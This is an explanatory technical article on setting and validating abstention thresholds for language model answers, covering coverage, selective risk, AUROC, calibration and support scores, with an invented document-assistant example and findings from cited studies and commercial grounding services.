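# Setting and validating a threshold for abstention in language model systems

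## What an abstention rule is and how its results are counted

In machine learning, abstention means that a system withholds an output that is likely to be wrong. Large language models, the programs that generate text for chatbots and document assistants, answer nearly every question, and their false answers read as fluently as their true ones. An operator can therefore add a procedure that scores each answer before the user sees it, and release only the answers that score well enough. Statisticians call this selective prediction, or classification with a reject option, and have studied it since the 1950s.

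Let $x$ be a question and any source text supplied with it, $y$ the model's answer, and $s(x,y)$ the support score, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the evidence, a judge or the model's own confidence backs the answer. A judge is a language model that scores or labels another model's output. The operator fixes a threshold $\tau$, and the system releases $y$ if $s(x,y) \ge \tau$ and abstains otherwise. Abstaining means only withholding the answer. The rule doesn't determine whether the system then refuses the question, checks the answer again or sends it to a person. The system applies the threshold after the model has produced its answer, so the operator can change it without retraining anything.

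Some researchers score risk instead of support, which reverses the inequality. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues release an answer when its risk score is at or below the threshold. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, uses "abstention" more broadly, to include hedged and partly refused answers. Counting results requires the narrower sense, in which the system either releases or withholds each answer.

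Two numbers describe what a threshold does. Coverage is the share of all answers that the system releases. Selective risk is the share of the released answers that are wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the definitions that most later work uses. With $g = 1$ for a released answer and $g = 0$ for a withheld one, and a loss $\ell$ that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one,

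$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell \cdot g]}{\mathbb{E}[g]}.$$

The second formula divides the released errors by the released answers. If an operator divides by all questions instead, the figure falls whenever the system withholds more answers, even if it chooses them at random. With the second formula, a random score leaves selective risk, on average, at the base risk, which is the share of wrong answers when the system withholds nothing.

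### The running example

The following numbers are invented, and later sections return to them. A company runs an assistant that uses the company's documents to answer questions. People labelled 1,000 of its answers as supported or unsupported by the documents, and 140 were unsupported, so the base risk is 14%. The last two columns show the result of setting the threshold at the lower edge of each band, so that the system releases answers in that band and all higher bands.

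| Score band | Answers | Unsupported | Share of the band | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and above | 400 | 8 | 2% | 40% | 2.0% (8 of 400) |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 60% | 3.3% (20 of 600) |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 150 | 18 | 12% | 75% | 5.1% (38 of 750) |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 150 | 42 | 28% | 90% | 8.9% (80 of 900) |
| below 0.5 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 100% | 14.0% (140 of 1,000) |

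The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. Each point on it is a possible operating point, that is, a threshold together with the coverage and selective risk it produces. Selective risk is an average over all released answers, so it changes more slowly than the quality of the answers added as the threshold falls. When the operator lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, selective risk rises only from 3.3% to 5.1%, even though 12% of the 150 newly released answers are unsupported.

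*Coverage at risk* is the largest coverage on the curve whose selective risk stays within a given limit. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports it alongside other measures. With the five thresholds above, the assistant covers 40% of questions at a limit of 3% and 90% at a limit of 10%. At a limit of 5% it covers 60%, because the 0.7 threshold gives 38 unsupported answers in 750, one more than the limit allows.

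The best possible curve would come from a score that ranked all 860 supported answers ahead of all 140 unsupported ones. Selective risk would then be zero up to 86% coverage. At 90% coverage, the system would release 40 unsupported answers among 900, or 4.4%, compared with 80 for the assistant in the example. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) attribute the gap between the real and ideal curves to questions whose answers nobody could predict, a model too weak for the task, a score that ranks answers in the wrong order, random variation in a small sample, and other causes, including imperfect training and changes in the inputs. Only the ranking errors come from the score alone, so a poor curve does not always mean that the operator needs a better score.

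### From character recognition to language models

The reject option comes from work on machines that read print. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated the reading of worn or noisy characters as a statistical decision problem. The designer assigns a weight to each kind of error, to rejection and to correct recognition, then finds the system with the lowest expected loss. Alternatively, the designer fixes a rejection rate and minimizes errors. Highleyman (1962) stated the convention, still used in selective risk, that a rejection does not count as an error. Chow (1970) gave a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate of the best possible system. That system accepts a character when the probability of its most likely reading is above a cut-off, which depends on the weight given to rejection.

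Chow assumed that the designer knows the statistics of the characters and of the noise. El-Yaniv and Wiener dropped this assumption and asked what can be guaranteed from a finite set of labelled examples. In their motivating case, a user wants the largest coverage possible with an error of at most, say, 2%. They worked in a noise-free setting, where some rule available to the learner is exactly right. Even in this setting, they constructed a distribution of inputs for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary, on which any method that guarantees zero error must reject everything. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applies the approach to image classifiers. The user chooses a risk level, and the procedure builds a rejection rule that meets it with high probability.

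The definitions apply to language models almost unchanged. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), for instance, uses the same coverage, selective risk and curve, and summarises the curve by the area under it. A character reader, however, chooses from a short, closed list, and its probability for each entry is a natural score. Because a language model writes free text, in which the same answer can be worded in many ways, the operator has to supply a score and decide what counts as wrong.

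### Backed, true, answerable

A machine that reads letters makes an error when it mistakes one letter for another, such as an A for an H. A document assistant can make several kinds of error, which need different remedies. Suppose a staff handbook grants 20 days of leave, but the company raised the allowance to 25 last spring and never updated the handbook.

- An assistant that answers "20 days" has the handbook behind it, and the answer is false.
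- If it answers "25 days", perhaps because a newer notice was in its training data, the answer is true and the handbook does not back it.
- Now an employee asks about leave for jury service, a subject that the handbook never mentions. No specific figure can have its backing, though a guess might happen to be true. The useful reply is that the handbook does not cover the matter.

An answer is grounded if the source text supports it, and true if it matches the world. Sufficiency can be judged before any answer exists, because it depends only on whether the source contains enough to settle the question. A threshold on a grounding score can stop the "25 days" answer but not the "20 days" answer, which requires a corrected handbook. It can also withhold a guess about jury service, but it cannot find the document needed to replace that guess with an answer.

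In the running example, the labels record grounding, which means whether the company's documents support an answer. At the 0.9 threshold, the documents do not support 2.0% of the released answers. If half the documents were out of date, that figure would stay the same, however many employees received false answers.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) shows how a system can distinguish some of these cases when it checks scientific claims. A language model splits the claim into the minimal conditions that must hold for it to be right. Another model, trained to classify whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, compares each condition with each sentence of the evidence. The system marks a condition as contradicted if the strongest contradiction passes a fixed cut-off. It marks the condition as supported if the strongest entailment passes its own cut-off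 and no contradiction passes the other. Otherwise it records the evidence as missing, and does not treat neutral sentences as weak support. The claim counts as supported only if every critical condition is supported, and a single contradicted critical condition refutes it. All other claims receive the verdict "not enough information".

The system then applies a confidence threshold to the verdict. It defines confidence as the largest gap between the entailment and contradiction scores on any critical condition. When all the evidence is neutral, both scores are low and the gap is close to zero. The verdict "not enough information" is then correct, but a strict threshold withholds it, which again confuses that verdict with an abstention. The user gets no answer instead of being told that the sources do not settle the question.

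Wen and colleagues' formal framework uses separate functions for whether a query can be answered and how confident the model is in its response. A third function covers whether the query and response accord with human values, which concerns what a system should answer and falls outside error counting. They warn that confidence is a poor way to detect unanswerable questions. Papers also define "hallucination" differently. Phillips and colleagues use it for any incorrect answer, whereas *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* uses it only for ungrounded content and calls other mistakes errors. A published hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

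### Good ranking does not fix the error rate at a threshold

Researchers often compare scores by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every threshold, this curve plots the share of wrong answers that the rule catches against the share of right answers that it catches by mistake. The area equals the probability that the score puts a randomly chosen wrong answer and a randomly chosen right answer in the correct order, with ties counting half (*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). A value of 0.5 means the score does no better than chance, and 1.0 means it separates wrong answers from right ones perfectly.

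The running example has 860 × 140 = 120,400 such pairs. If answers in the same band count as ties, the score gets credit for 101,600 pairs, an AUROC of 0.84. A second score, also invented, sorts the same 1,000 answers into bands of the same sizes but distributes the unsupported ones differently, putting 20, 6, 6, 18 and 90 in the bands from top to bottom. It also gets credit for exactly 101,600 pairs.

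| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk, assistant's score | Selective risk, rival score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| none | 100% | 14.0% | 14.0% |

An operator who tolerates a 3% error rate can use the assistant's score at 40% coverage, but can't use the rival score at any of these thresholds. One who tolerates 6% should prefer the rival, which allows 90% coverage rather than 75%. The AUROC averages over all pairs, including the many that match an obviously bad answer with a decent one, and the rival ranks those pairs well. It is weaker at separating right from wrong among the answers with the highest scores, which are the only ones a strict threshold releases.

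The same thing happens with real scores. Phillips and colleagues tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three question-answering benchmarks. One of their scores was semantic entropy, which samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same, and treats a wide spread of meanings as a sign of error. For the model Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.844, close to the invented 0.84. But a substantial fraction of the questions had an entropy near zero, and these included both right answers and wrong ones that the model repeated every time. No threshold can separate answers with equal scores. With another model, Ministral 8B, on the biomedical benchmark BioASQ, the entropy-based scores could not bring selective risk down to 15% at any useful coverage, and when the researchers tuned the threshold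 to a strict target, the error rate on fresh questions was well above that target. These were small models giving short answers, and Phillips and colleagues say that larger ones may fail differently, though the arithmetic of the two tables does not depend on model size.

AUROC is also unaffected by how common errors are, because it compares one wrong answer with one right answer at a time. If the number of unsupported answers in every band of the running example tripled, AUROC would stay at 0.84, but selective risk at the 0.9 threshold would rise from 2.0% to 5.8% (24 of 416).

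### What calibration adds

A score is calibrated if 90% of the answers that score 0.9 are right, and likewise for every other value. Ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so a score can be calibrated without ranking answers well, or rank them well without being calibrated. If every answer in the running example scored 0.86, the score would be perfectly calibrated, because 86% of the answers are supported. It would also be useless for abstention, because any threshold would release all of the answers or none. The assistant's actual score ranks the bands correctly but is not calibrated. Of the answers it scores between 0.8 and 0.9, 94% are supported, as are 88% of those between 0.7 and 0.8, so the scores in these bands are too low.

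If the score is calibrated, answers that score exactly 0.8 are wrong 20% of the time. With a threshold of 0.8, the error rate across all released answers is lower, because most of them score higher. How much lower depends on how their scores are distributed.

An operator can repair the calibration by replacing each band's scores with the observed share of supported answers: 0.98, 0.94, 0.88, 0.72 and 0.40. This keeps the bands in the same order, so the best 600 answers are the same as before and include the same 20 unsupported ones. Rabanser and Papernot prove that recalibration that preserves order never changes which answers are released at a given coverage. They note that grouping scores into bands does some harm, because it erases the order within each band. They also tested recalibration on CIFAR-100, a standard set of labelled images. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw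 outputs by one constant before converting them to probabilities, improved the calibration of the scores but left the distance from the ideal curve largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which reorders the answers, reduced that distance most. Their main experiments use image classifiers, with only a preliminary test on language models, but the proof covers any score.

Recalibration does change which answers pass a threshold written as a fixed number. If the company's rule reads "release at 0.8 and above" and an engineer recalibrates the score as just described, answers that used to score between 0.7 and 0.8 now score 0.88. The system then releases 750 answers instead of 600, and selective risk rises from 3.3% to 5.1%, although nobody has changed the rule.

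### What the withheld answers contain

At the 0.8 threshold, the assistant releases 600 answers and withholds 400. The withheld answers include 120 of the 140 unsupported answers, which the rule is meant to catch. The other 280, or 70% of those withheld, were sound.

Each increase in the threshold withholds more sound answers per unsupported answer stopped than the one before. A threshold of 0.5 stops 60 unsupported answers and withholds 40 sound ones. Raising it to 0.7 stops another 42 unsupported answers and withholds another 108 sound ones, and raising it to 0.8 stops 18 more and withholds 132 more. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 stops only 12 more unsupported answers and withholds another 188 sound ones, or about 16 for each unsupported answer stopped.

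Selective risk does not measure any of this, because withheld answers are counted in neither the numerator nor the denominator. Abdaljalil and colleagues make this omission explicit in their loss ordering, which assigns zero loss to an abstention and a higher loss to either kind of error. On its own, that ordering would favour withholding every answer, and only a coverage requirement prevents this.

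One way to handle withheld answers is to send them to a human expert. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* explores this arrangement for medicine, as a middle ground between software that runs unsupervised and software whose every use a clinician oversees. The algorithm gives guidance on the easy cases and refers the difficult ones to the expert. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, gives the economic reason, which is that expert time is scarce and does the most good on uncertain cases. In the company example, a reviewer would have to check 400 of every 1,000 answers. Of those 400, 120 (30%) are unsupported, compared with 14% of all answers, and a reviewer in a hurry has to find them among 280 that are fine. Any unsupported answers the reviewer misses reach users, in addition to the 20 that the threshold already let through.

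## The support score: where it comes from and what it means

The running example included a ready-made support score, but in practice an operator has to build or buy one. Some kinds of score are based on comparing the answer with the source text. Others depend only on the behaviour of the model that wrote the answer, and two kinds can be computed before there is an answer.

| Kind of score | Computed from | Extra work per answer |
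|---|---|---|
| Entailment checker | source text, answer | a small classifier runs on each claim and passage |
| Judge | question, source text, answer | one or more calls to a language model |
| Stated confidence | the answering model's own report | a few more words of output |
| Agreement across samples | several answers to the same question | several more generations |
| Retrieval similarity | question, source text | none |
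| Sufficiency rating | question, source text | one call to a language model |

A 0.8 from one of these scores can mean something quite different from a 0.8 from another, even though rescaling them all to run from 0 to 1 makes them look interchangeable.

### Comparing the answer with the source

An entailment checker is a classifier that takes a passage and a claim and returns the probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. The operator uses the probability of entailment as the support score. This score alone doesn't distinguish claims the passage contradicts from claims it doesn't cover. With the staff handbook from the previous section, the claim "staff get 25 days of leave" and any figure for jury service should both score low, although the handbook contradicts the first and doesn't cover the second.

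Many checkers read one passage at a time. Suppose one page of the handbook sets the allowance at 20 days and another gives half-time staff half of it. The claim "half-time staff get 10 days" follows only from the two pages together, so a checker that reads them separately may give it a low score. Reading the whole source at once helps if the source is short enough for the model. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, measured the difference on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written summaries and answers in which people marked the unsupported parts. MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against documents, had an AUROC for single sentences of 0.792 when it read the source in pieces and 0.831 when it read the source whole.

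A judge receives the question, the source and the answer, along with an instruction such as "Does the source support this answer? Reply yes or no." The operator can use the reply itself as the score, but it has only two possible values, which leaves almost no choice of where to set a threshold. A finer score comes from the probabilities that the judge computes before it writes its first word. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.08, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. Bouke's judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, scores one sentence at a time this way.

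The table gives the AUROC of several scores on the same sentences, using the best variant of each. TofuEval contains summaries of meetings, and RAGBench contains short answers to questions.

| Score | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| AlignScore (trained fact-checker) | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck (trained fact-checker) | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
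| Judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |
| Likelihood with and without the source | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |

The judge ranks sentences best on all three sets, though even it does not rank them well on RAGBench. Bouke estimates that it needs about 28 times as much computation per sentence as MiniCheck does when MiniCheck reads the whole source. A judge's scores also depend on the wording of the instruction, and it may share errors with the model whose answers it checks.

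The last row of the table is a cheaper method that needs no trained checker. A language model computes how probable the answer's words are when it has the source and when it does not. Let $a_i$ be the probability of the sentence's $i$-th token (a word or part of a word) with the source, and $b_i$ its probability without. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, the score is the average logarithm of their ratio:

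$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{a_i}{b_i}.$$

Removing the source should make a sentence much less probable if the source supports it, but should change the probability little if the sentence came from the model's general knowledge. Two passes of a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave an AUROC of 0.717 on RAGTruth, with about 1/47 of the judge's computation. The method fails when the scoring model learned the answer in training, because a supported sentence then stays probable without the source. Bouke attributes the weak result on RAGBench to this. The method can also miss an unsupported sentence on the same topic as the source, because the source can make that sentence more probable too.

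### The confidence of the model that answered

The operator can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports a pilot that did this with CaseHOLD, a set of excerpts from United States court opinions. Each excerpt cites a case, and the task is to choose that case's holding (a statement of what the court decided) from a list. In some items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made an added option, "none of these", the right answer. GPT-6 Luna, a model from OpenAI, answered 1,000 items and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. When no listed holding was correct, it still chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91. For the average to be that high, more than half of these wrong choices must have scored at least 80, so a threshold of 80 would have released them.

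The usual measure of this mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by score, finds the difference between each bin's average score and its share of right answers, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its size. In the running example, if every score lay at the middle of its band, the differences would be 3, 9, 13, 12 and 15 percentage points from the top band to the bottom, giving an ECE of 0.08. GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.29. On the same items, Demir measured 0.07 and 0.08 for two "decision models", language models built to return a probability for each option instead of writing text.

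The stated confidence did carry some information. Abstaining whenever it fell below 0.90 cut wrong choices to about the level Demir got by using a decision model to veto answers. But Demir notes that an operator has to use labelled data to find this cut-off.

The model's word probabilities give another measure of its confidence. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a low value means the model assigned high probabilities to the tokens in its sentence. Fluent text gets a low perplexity whether or not the source supports it. In Bouke's test on RAGTruth, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.548 for sentence length.

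Agreement across samples uses the model's behaviour instead of its report. Semantic entropy, from the previous section, is one way to measure it. If a fraction $p_k$ of the sampled answers falls in the group with meaning $k$, a simple form of the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Suppose that, of ten answers about annual leave, seven give 20 days, two give 25 and one gives 22. The entropy $H$ is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. The support score is $1 - H / \ln 10$, which here is 0.65. The program that groups the answers may fail to recognise that "20 days" and "four working weeks" mean the same.

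A more serious problem is that ten answers of "25 days" also give an entropy of zero and a support score of 1, even if the handbook allowance is 20, because the calculation doesn't compare the answers with the handbook. The results of Phillips and colleagues in the previous section showed that models repeat some of their errors every time. Agreement is therefore most useful for questions on which the model is guessing. Measuring agreement also multiplies the compute needed for each answer by the number of samples.

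### Scores that exist before the answer

Document assistants usually find their source text by search, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation. A retrieval model turns the question and each document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores each document by how close its embedding is to the question's. The search already computes this similarity, which makes it an obvious candidate for the support score. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building such assistants, let the operator drop documents whose similarity is below a fixed value.

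A high similarity shows that a document is about the same subject as the question, but not that it contains the answer. Suppose an employee asks how much leave staff had before the handbook's last revision. The current page on leave matches the question closely but covers the wrong year. Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *The Magnitude Mirage*, tested how well retrieval scores predict whether a search has found anything useful, using 11 retrieval models and 28 data sets. They counted a search as successful if at least one relevant document appeared among the first $k$ results.

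With the retrieval model Instructor-Large and $k = 25$, the highest similarity had an average AUROC of 0.583 on four data sets of ordinary searches. The score gap, which is the difference between the highest and the 25th similarity, averaged 0.724. The gap helps because the same top score can mean different things. If the top document scores 0.85 and the 25th scores 0.83, nothing stands out, but if the 25th scores 0.60, the search has probably found something specific. Instructor-Large is an unfavourable case for the highest similarity, which reached about 0.75 with two other retrieval models on the same data. On BRIGHT, however, whose questions require reasoning beyond matching subjects, the highest similarity stayed between 0.520 and 0.611 for every model. The score gap did better there, but only moderately well.

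Holdcroft and colleagues then gave the five best documents to a language model, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Without abstention, 36.5% of the answers on BRIGHT were wrong. When the system answered only the 10% of questions with the highest top similarity, 34.2% of those answers were still wrong, a reduction of only 2.3 percentage points. When it selected the same share of questions by score gap, 25.9% were wrong.

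Relevance alone is therefore a poor guide. Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* proposes asking whether the retrieved text contains enough information to answer the question. The underlying paper, *Sufficient Context* (2024), describes an "autorater", a language model that is given the question and the retrieved documents, but no answer, and labels the documents sufficient or insufficient. According to Search Engine Journal, the best version used Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example in the prompt, and its labels were 93% accurate. Another language model then marked each response as correct, an abstention or a hallucination, which here means any incorrect answer.

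A mistake in the wording of the rating prompt could reverse the score. In the appendix, the prompt for a second rater, FLAMe, has its two definitions swapped, so that "sufficient" is defined as meaning that the documents are not sufficient, and vice versa. This may only be a slip in the printed version, but in a working system the operator would notice such a mistake only by comparing the ratings with labelled examples.

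Sufficiency only weakly predicts whether an answer is right. In one standard data set, the autorater found the documents insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. Yet the strongest models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the documents were insufficient, presumably by using what they had learned in training or guessing well from partial evidence. Abstaining whenever the documents were insufficient would lose all of those correct answers. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 often hallucinated or abstained even when the documents were sufficient. The researchers therefore based the abstention decision on both sufficiency and the model's confidence. For Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% among the questions they answered.

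Whether those correct but unsupported answers should count as errors depends on what the operator has promised. They do count as errors under the grounding labels of the running example. An operator who cares about truth has a harder problem, because Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, prove that no rule that uses only the retrieved evidence can accept every true claim missing from that evidence and also reject every false one. The proof considers two worlds that produce the same documents but differ on a fact the documents leave out. The rule has the same input both times, so it must make the same decision, which is wrong in one of the worlds. Li and Song add that a better search method or a stronger model cannot help if the evidence stays the same. In the handbook example, no score computed from the handbook can show whether a guess about jury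 service is true.

### From claim scores to an answer score

A typical answer contains several claims, and a checker scores each one. The operator then has to combine those scores into one number. The table shows three ways to do this, using hypothetical answers with ten claims each.

| Claim scores | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten sound claims at 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| nine sound claims at 0.98, one false claim at 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
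| nine sound claims at 0.98, one sound claim that the checker scores 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

At a threshold of 0.8, using the mean releases all three answers, including the one with a false claim. One false claim among ten can lower the mean by at most 0.1, and by less in a longer answer. Using the minimum withholds that answer, but also withholds the last one, where the checker made the only mistake. The product equals the probability that every claim is sound if the claim scores are calibrated and the errors are independent. It falls as answers get longer, so adding two sound claims scored at 0.98 would lower the first answer's score from 0.82 to 0.78, below the threshold.

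Taking the minimum penalises long answers too. If a checker wrongly gives a low score to 2% of sound claims, and these errors are independent, the rule withholds 2% of sound answers with one claim and 18% of sound answers with ten.

The choice of rule should depend on how the answers were labelled. If people labelled an answer as unsupported whenever any claim in it was unsupported, the minimum is the natural choice, because it is low in exactly that case. Bouke compared the two rules under this labelling criterion, using the likelihood gap from the 14-billion-parameter scorer. The lowest sentence score had an AUROC of 0.814 on RAGTruth and 0.697 on TofuEval, compared with 0.736 and 0.608 for the average over the answer. The difference was not statistically significant on RAGBench, or on RAGTruth with the smaller scoring models. If a partly false answer is still useful, as with a list of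 suggestions that the user will check anyway, the mean is easier to defend. With claim scores, a system can also delete one unsupported sentence and keep the rest.

The support score also depends on what counts as a claim. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that treats each sentence as one claim and counts it as grounded only if the supplied texts support all of it. The service returns a support score from 0 to 1 that "loosely approximates" the fraction of grounded claims. For the answer "Titanic was directed by James Cameron. It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", the score is 0.54. Kate Winslet did star in the film, but the whole second sentence counts as ungrounded because Brad Pitt did not. If the service split that sentence into two claims, two of the three claims would be grounded, and the fraction would rise from 0.5 to about 0.67. The score does not match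 the fraction exactly, since another two-sentence answer scores 0.95 although both sentences are supported, and a third scores 0.99.

A score that follows the fraction of grounded claims behaves like the mean in the table. A ten-sentence answer with one invented claim would score around 0.9. Google Cloud can also return a score for each claim, and an operator who wants a stricter rule can use the lowest one.

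### Default numbers in commercial services

The same Google service has a citation threshold, set to 0.6 by default, which controls how strongly a supplied text must support a claim before the service cites that text. A higher value produces fewer but stronger citations. This setting is easy to mistake for an abstention threshold, but Google Cloud gives no default cut-off for the support score itself. An operator who used 0.6 as an abstention threshold would withhold the Brad Pitt answer, which scored 0.54. If the answer contained two more true sentences, three of its four claims would be grounded and it would probably pass.

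Amazon's equivalent does use a threshold to block answers. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a service that gives each response a grounding score and a relevance score. The relevance score measures whether the response addresses the question. For a question about the capital of Japan, the response "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but irrelevant. The service blocks a response if either score is below its threshold, which the operator can set anywhere from 0 to 0.99. A threshold of 1 is not allowed because it would block every response.

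AWS calls 0.7 a reasonable starting point for both thresholds, but only for conversational and reasoning uses on its Standard tier. Its Classic tier is stricter and lowers the score for a reasonable inference or a conversational phrase that the source does not contain. The same response can score differently on the two tiers, and AWS tells customers who switch to test their thresholds again on their own data. Some may switch without noticing, because the service resets a Standard-tier configuration to Classic if an operator updates it and leaves out the tier setting. The same 0.7 threshold then applies to scores computed differently.

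Neither company gives an error rate for answers that score above these values, and neither could without knowing the customer's documents and questions. The defaults are starting points for testing.

### Giving the numbers a stable meaning

Calibration methods use labelled examples to convert raw scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling has one adjustable constant, $T$. For a score $s$ between 0 and 1, it divides the log-odds by $T$ and converts the result back:

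$$s' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With $T = 2$, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.5 does not change. Values of $T$ above 1 pull all scores towards 0.5, and values below 1 push them away from it, so the method suits a model whose scores are too extreme, or not extreme enough, on both sides of 0.5. The operator picks the $T$ that makes the labelled outcomes most probable.

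The scores in the running example have a different fault, because they are too low everywhere. In the lowest band, the middle score of 0.25 should rise to 0.40, towards 0.5. In the second band, 0.85 should rise to 0.94, away from 0.5. No single $T$ does both. Logistic calibration, also called Platt scaling, adds a second constant:

$$s' = \sigma\!\left(a + b\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}\right).$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 1$, the middle scores of the five bands become 0.98, 0.93, 0.87, 0.77 and 0.43. The observed shares of supported answers are 0.98, 0.94, 0.88, 0.72 and 0.40, so a single shift corrects most of the error. As long as $b$ is positive, the order of the answers stays the same, and so does the risk-coverage curve. A threshold of 0.8 now corresponds to roughly an 80% chance of being right, at least on data like the calibration examples.

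In *BELIEFRAG*, Pu (2026) tested whether that meaning carries over to other data, using six question-answering data sets. BeliefRAG is a controller that decides after each search whether to answer, search again or give up. It computes seven measures of the evidence, including relevance, support, conflict and the share of needed information still missing. A logistic model then combines them into one probability that the language model will answer correctly. Pu fitted the logistic model on 300 examples from one data set, HotpotQA, and used a further 156 examples to choose between versions by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Pu then used the chosen version unchanged on all six sets.

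Before calibration, the median score differed between data sets by as much as 0.352, so a fixed threshold could fall near the top of the scores in one set and near the bottom in another. After calibration, the largest difference was 0.048. This is useful because a fixed threshold then cuts the scores at a similar place in each set, but it does not show that a given score means the same chance of being right in each. Some sets are harder than others, and the overlap between BeliefRAG's answers and the reference answers ranged from 0.410 on one set to 0.766 on another. A score calibrated separately on each set should usually be higher on the easier one. The operator would have to count the errors above the threshold in each set to compare error rates, and with 100 questions per set the counts would be rough.

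The calibrated score also became much worse at ranking answers when the evidence came from short web extracts instead of Wikipedia, with its average AUROC falling from 0.775 to 0.651. Because AUROC depends only on order, stretching or shifting the scores again could not have recovered the loss. Pu's score measures the chance that the answer is correct, not whether the documents support it. The prompt asks for a best answer even when the documents are incomplete, so a high score may reflect what the model learned in training.

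Further training can improve both the ranking and the calibration of a scoring model. Demir used the option probabilities of Qwen3-8B, an open model, as scores on the legal task. The scores were poor at first, with an ECE of 0.504 and an AUROC of 0.658 for telling items without a correct holding from the rest. Demir then trained the model on 10,000 items to reproduce the probabilities of Jev, a decision model, without using any correct answers. The ECE fell to 0.025, and the AUROC rose to 0.777, close to Jev's 0.784.

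### Combining several scores

Because the scores fail in different ways, a combination may do better than any one of them. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) combines scores for cases where the evidence is spread over several passages. A checker compares each claim with each passage and returns probabilities of support, refutation and neutrality. A simple system would then take the highest support probability or the average. The highest can mislead when one passage looks supportive but a necessary fact is missing from the others. In the average, a single passage that clearly refutes the claim is outweighed by many neutral ones.

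SURE-RAG instead summarises the whole set of comparisons. Its features include the strongest support, the strongest refutation, how much the passages disagree and how uncertain the search was. A logistic regression turns them into probabilities that the evidence supports the answer, refutes it or is insufficient. The final score is

$$s = P(\text{supported}) - \beta u,$$

where $u$ is a measure of uncertainty that rises with disagreement, conflict and missing support, and $\beta$ sets how much it counts. The system releases an answer only if "supported" is the most probable label and $s$ reaches the threshold. Since the penalty can change the order of answers, the combined score can produce a better risk-coverage curve, which recalibration alone cannot do. It is no longer a probability, however, and a value of 0.8 has no direct reading.

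Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 4,026 examples made from HotpotQA questions, whose answers require facts from more than one passage. They removed necessary passages from some examples and altered the answer in others. SURE-RAG and the simple rules used the same checker, so any difference in their results comes from how they combine its outputs.

| Selective risk at a coverage of | 30% | 50% | 70% |
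|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 31.8% | 40.5% | 53.4% |
| Average | 25.9% | 37.8% | 53.5% |
| SURE-RAG | 16.4% | 36.0% | 54.6% |

The advantage is large at 30% coverage and gone at 70%, probably because few supported answers were left to release by then, even with a better score. The supported answers that SURE-RAG released equaled 32% of the whole set at 50% coverage (0.5 × 0.64) and still 32% at 70%, so nearly all the additional answers were unsupported. Calibrating the score reduced its ECE from 0.030 to 0.020 but left the selective risk at 30% coverage practically unchanged, at 16.7%.

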